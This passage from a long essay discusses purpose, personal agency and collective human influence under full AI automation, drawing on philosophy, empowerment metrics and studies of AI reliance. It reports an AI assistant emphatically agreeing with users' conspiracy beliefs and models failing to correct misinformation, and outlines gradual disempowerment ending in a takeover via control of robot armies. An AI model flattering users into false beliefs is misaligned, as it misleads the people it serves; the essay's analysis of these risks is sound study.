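Their reaction suggests an objection, that play depends on something outside it being serious. A holiday is a relief from work, and people who have been on holiday for thirty years may not feel relieved. This isn't convincing as an account of how play feels, because small children play with complete absorption before they know what work is. The objection is stronger as a point about how people stay committed. A dairy farmer who is tired of her cows has to milk them anyway, while a chess player who is tired of chess can stop without any harm. Most difficult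 skills involve long stretches when practice is dull and progress is invisible, and a person with no outside reason to continue might give up one pursuit after another. Other players can supply some of that reason. A goalkeeper who stays in bed on Saturday lets down ten teammates, even though the match doesn't matter to anyone else.

### Chess after the computers won

Chess shows what happens to a difficult activity once machines are better at it than any person. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the gap has since become enormous. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, while the best programs reach about 3,600 on rating lists of their own. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the standard formula gives a rough idea of the difference. A player whose rating is *d* points below his opponent's can expect to score

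*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a gap of 718 points this comes to about 0.016, or fewer than two points in a hundred games.

People kept playing chess, and in December 2022 the website Chess.com announced that it had passed 100 million registered members. Many of those accounts are dormant or duplicates, and the pandemic and a popular television series both brought in new players, so the figure does not measure how machines affected interest in the game. But it does show that a game can thrive for decades after its best human players have lost any realistic chance of beating a free program.

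Chess players care who chooses the moves. Tournaments ban players who secretly consult a program, even though the program's moves are better. Correspondence chess is played over months by post or online, and its main federation allows computer assistance. Nearly all of its top-level games now end in draws. Chess has stayed lively as a human contest where the rules exclude machines, as one would expect from Suits's definition. Bostrom makes the same point about golf in Clearer Thinking, where he says people in utopia would have to build a ban on shortcuts into their goals.

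Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired three years later, he said that even if he became the best human player, there would be an entity he could not defeat. He had wanted to be the best player, not just the best human, and excluding machines from competition could not make that possible again. Most players had less to lose because they had never hoped to be the best at anything.

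Chess is an imperfect test because it never had a practical use. Sailing, horse riding and hand weaving are closer parallels because they were once useful, and people still do them for pleasure long after engines and power looms made them unnecessary. But far fewer people ride now than when horses were everyday transport, and those who do have chosen it from many pastimes, often with a job to pay for it. So useful skills can become pastimes that people love, but this has not yet happened to every useful skill in any society.

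### The experience machine

The claim that a good life includes achievement is the most basic part of the argument, and someone who thinks that only pleasure matters will reject it. Robert Nozick argued against that view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment called the experience machine. Its user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and has experiences she chose in advance, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While she is inside, she believes they are real. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in, and he took this to show that something matters to them besides how their lives feel. He said that people want to do certain things, not just to experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he argued that someone floating in a tank isn't any particular sort of person.

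Most people say they would refuse to connect to a machine like Nozick's. In experiments that the philosopher Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84% of participants declined. But they may have had other reasons for refusing, including fear that the machine might break and attachment to the life they already had. Psychologists call a preference for things as they are "status quo bias". In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for it by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, and that they could either stay in it or return to their real lives. He varied what he told them about those lives.

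| What students learned about their real life | Share who chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing | 46% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

About half of the participants chose to stay in the machine even when real life offered a fortune in Monaco. Nearly all would have left if people cared only about being in touch with reality, which suggests that attachment to a familiar life accounts for a good part of the usual refusal to enter the machine. Similarly, when Weijers asked about a stranger who had already unknowingly spent half his time in a machine, a small majority thought the stranger should choose the machine.

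But these results are hard to explain by status quo bias alone. Roughly half of De Brigard's students were willing to give up everyone they had ever known for a real life they knew nothing about. The group was small and the question was about science fiction, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, contact with reality seems to matter to many people, though less than Nozick supposed and not enough to make them choose a real life in prison.

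Status quo bias probably also affects how people react to descriptions of an automated utopia. Bostrom observes in Clearer Thinking that people's goals and their idea of themselves depend on their present circumstances, so a radically different life can seem like somebody else's. Reversing the question, as De Brigard did, is a useful check. Someone who had grown up in a world where nobody had to work might be horrified by a proposal to introduce jobs so that people could feel useful.

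The experience machine is not a close analogy for full automation, in which the houses, meals and friends would be real. Nozick's "result machine" comes closer, since it would bring about in the real world whatever its user would have brought about herself. He thought people would not want this to replace their own activity either, because they want to live their lives themselves. That seems right for a novelist or a mountaineer. But if a result machine could cure a doctor's patients more reliably than she could, keeping it switched off so that she could do the curing would put her own achievement ahead of their health. Doing things oneself may be part of a good life, but it has to come second when other people badly need the result.

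Part of the worry about purpose is about how people would feel without it, and that part may be the easiest to fix. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blog post about *Deep Utopia*, points out that sufficiently advanced technology could produce the feeling of meaning directly, so nobody would have to be bored. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another blogger's review, suggests that the need for purpose may be partly cultural, since some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to it. Both points weaken the prediction that people would be miserable without purpose, but neither addresses the view that achievement is good for people whether or not they miss it. Someone who holds that view would regard an engineered feeling of meaning as one more product of the experience machine.

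That person could appeal to Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life. As Hammerton explains, Metz holds that a meaningful life is oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. By that standard, people whose efforts were entirely redundant would lack an essential ingredient of a meaningful life. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be virtuous and to love and appreciate the good things around you, which people in utopia would have every opportunity to do. He offers a theory of meaning on which this can be enough, but Hammerton notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals, or say how much pleasure and beauty it would take to make up for a lack of meaning. Without such a weighting, even someone who accepted every premise of the argument could not tell whether people in utopia would be worse off than we are.

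### Children, retirees and freeloaders

Bostrom gave a simpler reason for optimism in 2026 on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*. He said some people already live without working and seem to do well. Young children play, invent things and spend time with their friends. Retired people travel, see their grandchildren and play golf if they have enough money and perfect health.

A blogger who writes as The AI Philosopher found this ridiculous. He recalls scrounging lunches from his friends at school. Later, his university fraternity made new members wash dishes and mop floors every night, and he learned there that a group has no place for people who take without giving. He says children can play all day only because adults work to support them, and everyone expects them to do their share when they grow up. Retirees have already done their share, he argues, but in Bostrom's utopia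 nobody would ever contribute anything.

Part of this objection is about fairness, and full automation would largely answer it. A boy who eats his friend's pizza takes food from his friend, and a student who skips the mopping makes the others do more of it. If machines do all the work, one person's idleness doesn't make anyone else work harder. The fairness complaint would return if the machines had interests that mattered morally. Bostrom takes that possibility seriously and treats the ethics of digital minds as a separate problem that humanity would have to solve before reaching any utopia.

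The other part is about what people need. The AI Philosopher thinks that only what people earn has value in life, which can't be right, since nobody earns a mother's love or a fine morning. His best example is a video game that becomes dull within minutes once a child uses cheat codes. This is evidence that people need challenges, not that they need to contribute, because a child who plays honestly is no more useful to anyone than one who cheats. The example fits Suits and Danaher better than the objection.

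Bostrom's examples have weaknesses too. Much of children's play prepares them for life as competent, independent adults, and a ten-year-old might be dismayed to learn that he would stay ten forever. Adults also make most of his important decisions for him. Today's retirees have careers to look back on, unlike people who had never worked. Bostrom's book also discusses historical societies with a developed culture of leisure. Some of their members never worked at all, and in that respect they may be a better guide than retirees. But the leisured classes usually had servants below them and often had estates or governments to run, and not everybody can be a member of an elite.

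A defender of contribution could drop the complaint about freeloading and say instead that helping someone in need is good for the helper. This is plausible and would explain why volunteers get more out of their work when they feel appreciated. But someone has to be in need first, which is usually bad for them. A nurse who loves her job doesn't hope for more sick people, and if a cure put her out of work, she would have reason to be glad as well as sorry. If a fully automated society met everyone's needs, the loss of opportunities to help would be a side effect of something very good, and it would be perverse to let people go hungry so that others could feed them. Utopia might therefore lack a valuable kind of contribution, but that isn't a strong reason to prevent it.

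### What only a particular person can do

Machines would not be able to meet every need, because some are needs for a particular person. If a man promises his sister that he will be at her wedding and sends a robot instead, he has broken his promise, even if the robot dances better than he does. People would still have to keep promises to do something in person, but they could leave others to a robot, such as a promise to make sure there is enough wine.

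Bostrom generalises this. Suppose Anna wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Anna herself to do something, such as cook his birthday dinner. Anna then has a purpose she can't hand over to a machine, because a dinner cooked by a machine would not be what Ben wanted. Unlike getting a golf ball into a hole, this isn't a goal she made up to keep herself busy. Bostrom admits that the two-person version is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common. If a family has lit candles together every winter for generations, it doesn't keep up the tradition by having robots light them. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, adds the example of a wedding speech, which would disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it was.

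Bostrom expects "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, to matter more as urgent reasons for action disappear. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but become visible only when the sun goes down. These values can seem like a luxury while there is still injustice and pain to deal with, but in a world without emergencies they might reasonably take up much more of people's attention.

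Friendship and parenthood are the most important cases. Bostrom tells Bi that there is value in continuing an existing relationship with a particular person, even if a robot could do everything that person does and do it better. He suggests that something would still be wrong if a robot replaced a parent so perfectly that the child never noticed, because the child would be mistaken about who was bringing her up. This reasoning doesn't apply to all care. A patient who wakes in pain mostly wants the pain to stop, and may not mind who or what brings the medicine. But if she is frightened and wants her husband, a machine can't take his place, however good it is.

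A few occupations might also survive because people want a human to do them. Bostrom's examples are priests, prostitutes and politicians. However, these jobs don't require any particular person, so they would give purpose only to the few people who got them.

People might deliberately try to create more purposes of this kind. Bostrom suggests that you could give a friend a purpose by coming to want something only that friend can do. This works only if the want is genuine. A grandmother who knits a scarf because her grandson loves the ones she makes has a reason to finish it. If she learns that he already has plenty and asks for another each year to give her something to do, she may well stop knitting.

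Purposes that come from other people also depend on those people continuing to want human company. Greenberg has a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him, but she says some of her other friends would rather talk to an AI. Bostrom expects some artificial companions to become very compelling, and he wonders whether the idea that people should spend their time with other people is a deep truth or a habit of his generation. A person with a close family might hardly notice the change, but a widower with no children and few friends may have nobody who wants anything from him in particular. An AI companion he could tell his stories to as often as he liked might suit him very well. If many people in his position chose AI companions, those who still wanted human company would find it harder to get.

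## Control over one's own life

A widower who tells an AI companion his stories every evening may also start asking it for advice, such as whether to sell the house or how to answer his daughter's letter. If the advice is good, he will ask more often, and in a few years he may decide almost nothing without it. He can still ignore its advice, and the house is still his to sell, so it is hard to say what he has lost, if anything.

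### Four parts of personal agency

A person in full control of her life forms her own aims, has real options, has the skill to use them, and gets results that depend on her choices. Automation can strengthen some of these conditions and weaken others.

A man paralysed from the neck down may have carers who come at eight in the morning and seven in the evening, so he gets up when they arrive and goes to bed before they leave. A robot that could lift, dress and drive him at any hour would let him decide when to get up, go out and go to bed. The main skill he would need is giving instructions, which he can already do. For him, automation could bring the largest gain in agency of his adult life. The same robot would save a man who can dress himself only a few minutes a day, and after some years of using it he might become worse at dressing himself.

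The widower is in nearly the opposite position. He has as many options as ever, and his actions still have their usual effects, but he may become less skilled at making decisions, and his aims may gradually become ones that the companion suggested. How far this happens depends largely on what he asks. Asking what houses on his street sell for helps him pursue an aim he already has, whereas asking whether he ought to want to live nearer his daughter invites the companion to choose the aim for him.

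### Measuring control in bits

The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of control in *Empowerment* (2005). They treated the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line, that carries information from a person's actions to what she later perceives. Her empowerment is the most information the channel can carry:

*E* = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

Here *A* is her action and *S* is the state she perceives afterwards. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about that state before her action is known, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If each action has exactly one result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can bring about.

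Suppose the paralysed man can steer his powered wheelchair with his chin to the kitchen, the garden, the study or the front gate. Four actions with four different results give him log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now suppose a guardian system works out where he would be best off and takes him there whichever way he steers. If that is the garden, he always gets the best outcome, but only one result is possible, so he has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

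Most real cases lie in between. A chair that always refuses to go to the gate but otherwise obeys leaves him three possible outcomes, or about 1.58 bits. A faulty chair that obeys half the time and otherwise picks one of the four places at random leaves him only about 0.45 bits, although he can still reach every place. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports a related result for two agents, that interacting with an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict lowers the other's empowerment. People surrounded by capable machines might therefore keep more control if the machines followed strict, known rules than if they were lenient but erratic.

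A person's control also depends on the time span considered. If the chair takes the man wherever he likes during the day but always returns him to bed at nine, then at noon he has 2 bits of control over where he goes next but none over where he will be at ten that night. Similarly, a society could let people make every small choice freely while fixing how their lives turn out.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction to the measure also titled *Empowerment*, explain why an organism might want a high score. They observe that people think it is better to own a corkscrew even when they have no particular bottle in mind. Having options prepares an organism for needs it can't foresee. On this measure, an organism with no empowerment is equivalent to a dead one. That makes sense for an animal that must feed itself, but the man with the guardian system may be in excellent health despite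 scoring zero, because the measure counts only control and something else is keeping him alive.

A low score can still be bad for people. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) links the measure to "learned helplessness", the psychologist Martin Seligman's term for what happens to people when their actions seem to have random results or no results. It also cites experiments in which people found tasks frustrating when they had little empowerment. But someone who keeps failing at a task has a reason to be frustrated, and the man in the garden doesn't have that reason, so these experiments don't show that he would be unhappy.

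### What the measure leaves out

Empowerment doesn't depend on whether the options are worth having. If the guardian system took away the man's steering but let him choose among 1,024 colours for his bedroom lamp, his empowerment would rise from 2 bits to 10. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves more generally that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer to give her influence over things irrelevant to any goal she might have.

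They compare empowerment with a measure that starts from goals, which Heitzig developed with a colleague, Potham. In simplified form it is

*P* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)ᶻ

where *C*(*g*) is the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if she pursued it, and the sum covers every goal she might have. The exponent *z* sets how much reliability counts compared with breadth. If the man might want to go to any of the four places and the chair obeys him, each probability is 1 and *P* is 2. The lamp gets him to none of them and adds nothing. Under the guardian system he is certain to reach the garden and cannot reach the other three, so *P* is 0. With *z* = 2, he would also score 0 if he had an even chance of reaching any place he chose. With *z* = 1, the even chances would score 1 and the guardian would still score 0. So whether a reliable guardian is as good as an unreliable servant depends partly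 on an exponent that somebody has to choose.

The goal-based measure also captures skill, which empowerment ignores. Suppose someone rewires the chair so that each direction leads to a different wrong place. The man's empowerment is still 2 bits, because he could in principle learn the new wiring, but until he does, his probability of reaching each goal is zero. A passenger in an aircraft cockpit would likewise have very high empowerment and very little chance of landing safely.

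Neither measure would detect a change in the widower. Empowerment measures what he could do, so it stays the same when he starts following advice. The goal-based measure takes the list of possible goals as given, regardless of how he came to have them. A guardian that could read his mind would pose another problem, because it could meet every aim while making his actions irrelevant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that the machine doesn't know the person's goal. They do not claim that either measure would be a safe target for an AI to maximise.

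### What people hand over to AI now

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of how people give up control to AI assistants, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the team work at Anthropic, and few researchers outside the AI companies can examine such private conversations. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest on four-level scales from "none" to "severe". The researchers did not read the conversations themselves.

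The researchers looked for conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really her own, or with actions that did not fit her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these, Claude had typically agreed emphatically with something the user already believed, such as that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against her. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

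About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner and sent the text unchanged, while others asked it whether to shower or eat first.

These figures mostly describe risk, because a conversation seldom shows what happened next. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. A typical comment was "It wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message a month later is unlikely to tell Claude. However, the ratings are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the AI's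 ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level difference can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The results also cover only one company's product.

The same team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. They could not tell why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or fewer may have submitted ratings to complain about ordinary mistakes because Claude was making fewer of them.

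Users gave the risky conversations more thumbs up than average. Those who regretted what they had done were less satisfied, but those who had adopted a false belief were still more satisfied than average. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether people are keeping control, and a company that trained its assistant only on these ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

An assistant's design affects how much control people hand over to it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they considered supportive of human agency, using 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. Another AI model scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

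| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects a harmless but very unusual value | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim the user has made | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
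| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

More capable models did not consistently do better. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. This suggests the low scores come from how companies train their models rather than from a limit on what the models can do.

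Some of the marking is open to dispute. In the tests on important decisions, the user explicitly asks the model to decide and gives a reason, such as stress. A model gets a good mark for declining, even though that overrules the user's request. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, they agreed with one another less than the AI marker agreed with their average, so there may be no common view of what supporting agency requires. The tests also used only single messages, written in English by an AI, and the newest models tested date from 2025. A one-message test could not detect the widower's habit, which took years to form.

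### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

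A fall of six percentage points could mean that many people had an adenoma that went undetected. But the study was not a randomised trial. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the data ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so the later examinations took place in a pandemic winter, when the mix of patients may have been different. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

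A newer trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 Norwegian doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, only the improvement with AI was statistically significant. The rate for the six experienced doctors hardly changed, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

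The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not for others during the same weeks, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI. The Polish doctors may have carried that habit into examinations without AI, and they might have lost it if they had stopped using AI. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss of skill, and some of its less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

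Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unassisted detection did not decline in the three years after AI arrived, and an editorial on their study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide some loss of skill.

All these doctors still did colonoscopies themselves. Under full automation, the last doctors who had done one would eventually retire, and their successors would never have learned how. Doctors who stopped using an aid for a few months were fine, but it would be unwise to assume from this that people who never learned the procedure could take the work back.

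### When handing over a decision keeps control

Losing a skill does not always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that sailors who rely on satellite navigation have forgotten how to steer by the stars, but are no less able to act on their values. They still choose which harbour to sail to. Deference is also not bad in itself, since patients defer to doctors all the time.

A person who hands over a decision keeps control of it if she knows what she is handing over, can take it back, and could then handle it herself.

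It can be hard to know what one is handing over. A woman who asks an assistant to manage her savings should know what it is trying to achieve, how much it may risk and who earns a fee. She also needs another source of information, because otherwise she depends on the assistant to judge its own reliability. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs depended on it in this way. Most of them expressed no regret, so they had no reason to look for a second opinion.

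Being able to reverse a decision matters most when the arrangement has no end date. A patient under anaesthetic can't call off her operation, but she agreed to it beforehand and will be in charge again by the evening. Signing over all her medical decisions for life, even to an excellent machine, would be very different, because it would still bind her in thirty years, and she can't predict what she will want then.

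The right to reclaim a decision is of little use to someone who couldn't cope afterwards. To cope, she must be able to tell that something is wrong, know what she wants instead, and act on it. She doesn't have to be able to do the work herself. Hardly anyone can remove their own appendix, but a patient who distrusts her surgeon can find another. If all the surgeons were machines, she could still switch between them, as long as they were independent and didn't share the fault that worried her. An assistant that makes all her decisions could erode the abilities she needs to cope, though one that only drives the car or does the laundry probably would not.

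The widower could test himself by going without the companion for a month. If he found the month dull but still sold the house and wrote to his daughter, that would show he had been taking advice. If he could not decide what to have for lunch, the arrangement was no longer easy to leave, though he would still remember fifty years of making decisions, which could help him start again.

A girl who had such an assistant from birth would have no memory like that, and she would never have agreed to the arrangement. It is right for children to defer to their parents, but parents normally expect the deference to end, and they let a child make some bad choices in small matters so that she learns to make important decisions well. An assistant could do the same by holding back answers, which the learning tests in *HumanAgencyBench* reward. At fifteen she would know that it was holding back, and her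 parents would have to explain why she should spend an hour working out something it could tell her in a second.

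## Human influence over the economy, culture and the state

At eighteen, the girl with the assistant would get a vote that counted as much as anyone else's. Whether she and her fellow citizens could change anything by voting depends on their collective agency. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues published the best-known argument that they would lose this agency. They think people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI system disobeying an order.

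### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, although nothing guarantees they will continue to. They give two reasons for this. First, people steer institutions on purpose, mainly by voting and choosing what to buy. Second, institutions need people to do the work and the thinking, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. A supermarket chain, for example, has to keep its drivers and cashiers as well as please its customers. If its managers plan something cruel or stupid, some of the staff needed to carry it out will refuse, leak the plan or do it badly.

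Automation weakens both kinds of influence. A chain without staff has nobody who can refuse. Automation also weakens deliberate control, because people without wages have less to spend, and people who no longer do the work understand less about what they are voting on.

Many institutions also have incentives to do things that are bad for people. Casinos, for example, profit from addicts. Capable machines would act on these incentives more effectively than human employees do. Finally, the economy, culture and the state affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could slowly lose the ability to steer society, perhaps permanently.

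This could happen without any AI rebelling. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, and the combined result could still be something nobody wanted. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who worked on the argument with Kulveit, gives a familiar example in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Companies tend to become more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone inside can see it happening.

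Much depends on how much of people's influence comes from being needed. Duvenaud thinks most of it does. He says Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because free, educated citizens with secure property made those states rich and strong. The timing fits, since liberal democracy spread along with industry. But governments in rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, partly because pensioners vote. So voting can protect people who are not needed, at least while most of the other voters expect to grow old. Nobody has seen how well voting protects people when none of them are needed.

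### Spending and investment

In a market economy, companies make what people with money want. Suppose households buy 70% of what an economy produces, and the economy then grows twentyfold, mostly by making chips, robots and power stations for companies that make more of the same. If households buy twice as much as before, their share falls to 7%. They are better off, but companies have much less reason to consider them when deciding what to build next.

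This is relative disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with Indigenous cultures in North America. Many of their members today have antibiotics and electric light, which nobody on the continent had in 1491. But Indigenous peoples have had very little say in how the continent developed, including where its cities stand and which languages its schools teach. The comparison understates the harm they suffered. Epidemics, wars and forced removals first killed a large part of the population, and many Indigenous communities are still much poorer than their neighbours. Still, it shows that a people's living standards can rise over the same centuries that they lose control of their surroundings.

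Ordinary prudence could lead people to hand investment decisions to machines. A pension trustee has a legal duty to look after her members' money. If an AI adviser had outperformed human judgement for ten years, and she overruled it and lost money, the members might sue her, so she would learn to approve whatever it recommended. Duvenaud expects this attitude to spread to everything important, until letting a human surgeon operate seems as reckless as letting a child do it. He also expects investors to lose interest in universities and other ways of training people, because machines would give a better return.

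Duvenaud argues that owners can lose control, even though people would still own the machines and owners can tell a company what to do. The English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and often knew the entrepreneurs personally, but it mostly missed out on the new wealth. English kings also went from holding great power to being figureheads.

Aristocrats fared better than this suggests. The Duke of Bridgewater made a fortune from a canal that carried coal from his mines, and the Grosvenor family still owns a large part of central London. But aristocrats did lose political power. The House of Lords, for example, gave up its veto over most laws in 1911. Their history is therefore better evidence that rich owners can lose influence than that they lose their wealth. Duvenaud himself says he has no "slam-dunk story" about how people would lose their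 income from the machines. But most people own too little for their wealth to protect them, and he noted in August 2025 that ordinary savers could not buy shares directly in leading AI companies such as Anthropic.

### Ideas and media

For most of history, an idea survived only if people remembered it and passed it on. This put some limit on how harmful a culture could become, because a group whose beliefs ruined it tended to die out or copy its neighbours. The Shakers, for example, an American sect that practised celibacy, have dwindled to a handful of members. Duvenaud's own example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex, but they are a poor example because a crusade and the Inquisition destroyed them.

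AI systems can now write, translate and recommend, and they increasingly read one another's output. An idea could spread because machines keep repeating it, whether or not it benefits people. People would also get more of their opinions from machines. Duvenaud observes that people who once fought over the wording of Wikipedia articles now have reason to fight over how ChatGPT describes a controversy.

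Kulveit and colleagues worry that media companies that use AI to make their content more addictive will change what people want, and then how they vote. Giving everyone a faithful AI assistant might not fix this. Viewers already regret the hours they spend on clickbait, and its creators know that it's clickbait, but a creator who switches to long educational videos loses viewers to those who don't.

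*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the whole decline begins in culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust, but this is uncertain, and the source it cites dates from 2014. During the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The users saw noticeably different posts, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The experiments were short, and changing some people's feeds can't undo an effect on the society around them, so they don't rule out a larger influence, but they make it hard to treat that influence as established.

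Sharma and colleagues, who studied how people give up control to an AI assistant, describe how such private habits could add up. For example, a newspaper's reporters might let an AI choose the stories and the angle, which makes the paper faster and cheaper to produce than its rivals. The AI's choices would differ a little from what the reporters would have chosen. If other papers had to do the same to survive, the news would move away from what journalists value, even though a journalist's name would still appear on every article.

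### Writing and enforcing the law

Suppose a transport ministry has an AI draft a 4,000-page code for self-driving vehicles. No legislator can read it all, so each asks an AI for a summary and some amendments, and judges later ask an AI what the code means. Every vote follows the constitution, but people have not decided most of what the law contains.

In Wiblin's published highlights of the interview, Duvenaud predicts that politicians will gradually become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He thinks voters may well approve at first, because politicians with better advice will represent them better. When voters want to slow automation down, he expects some candidates to win by promising to keep people in charge, but then to find that competition leaves them no workable way to keep the promise.

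Enforcing the law takes people too, and they can refuse. When hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. Duvenaud points out that anyone planning a coup today has to convince many soldiers, and that if someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can phone a soldier they know and ask whether it's true. With an army of robots, whoever had administrator access would not need to convince anybody. He thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of influence followed by a sudden takeover, which the earlier loss makes easier.

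Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that a state's influence used to rest on its wealth and population, and expect it to depend increasingly on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A government that needs chips has to bargain with the companies that make them, whereas a king who needed soldiers and taxpayers had to bargain with his subjects.

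### When one repair causes another problem

People who were losing influence in one of these systems would naturally use another to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this can just move the problem from one system to another. Suppose wages collapse, and voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The payments would solve the immediate problem, but the government would then depend on a few AI companies for its revenue. Rich countries now get roughly half their tax revenue from income tax and social security contributions, which people pay mostly out of wages. Citizens would also depend on the government for their food, so they would have more to fear from opposing it.

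Duvenaud adds that citizens might also turn against one another. People who earn their own living can succeed without taking anything from others. But if everyone lives on shares of a fixed fund, a group that argues successfully for a larger share leaves less for the rest, who then have a reason to want it silenced. He concedes that people could instead work together to make the fund larger.

*Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. The proposal rests partly on the fear that governments that depend on taxes from AI will lose their incentive to look after citizens, so it recommends passing the tax before that happens. Acting early would help get the law passed, but something else would have to keep it in force once governments had lost that incentive.

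Similarly, if people asked the state to protect them from manipulative media, officials would gain more control over what everyone reads. But where elections are fair and courts are independent, moving a burden from the market to the state may do much more good than harm. The warning matters most if people are losing influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time, because no institution would then be strong enough to take on the burden.

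### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account always makes things worse. For instance, lost wages weaken people's political influence, and weaker influence lets automation go further. He thinks they neglect feedback in the other direction, in which people who lose their jobs get angry, organise, and slow or reverse the process.

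Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that new technology has rarely spread without resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. He thinks the skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also expects countries to diverge, so he thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely. For example, Europe's labour protections might reduce the harm to workers, while China's government can control the pace of deployment.

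He suggests that people could react to advanced AI before it exists. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI provoke a response strong enough to change how it develops. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it by alarming people in time.

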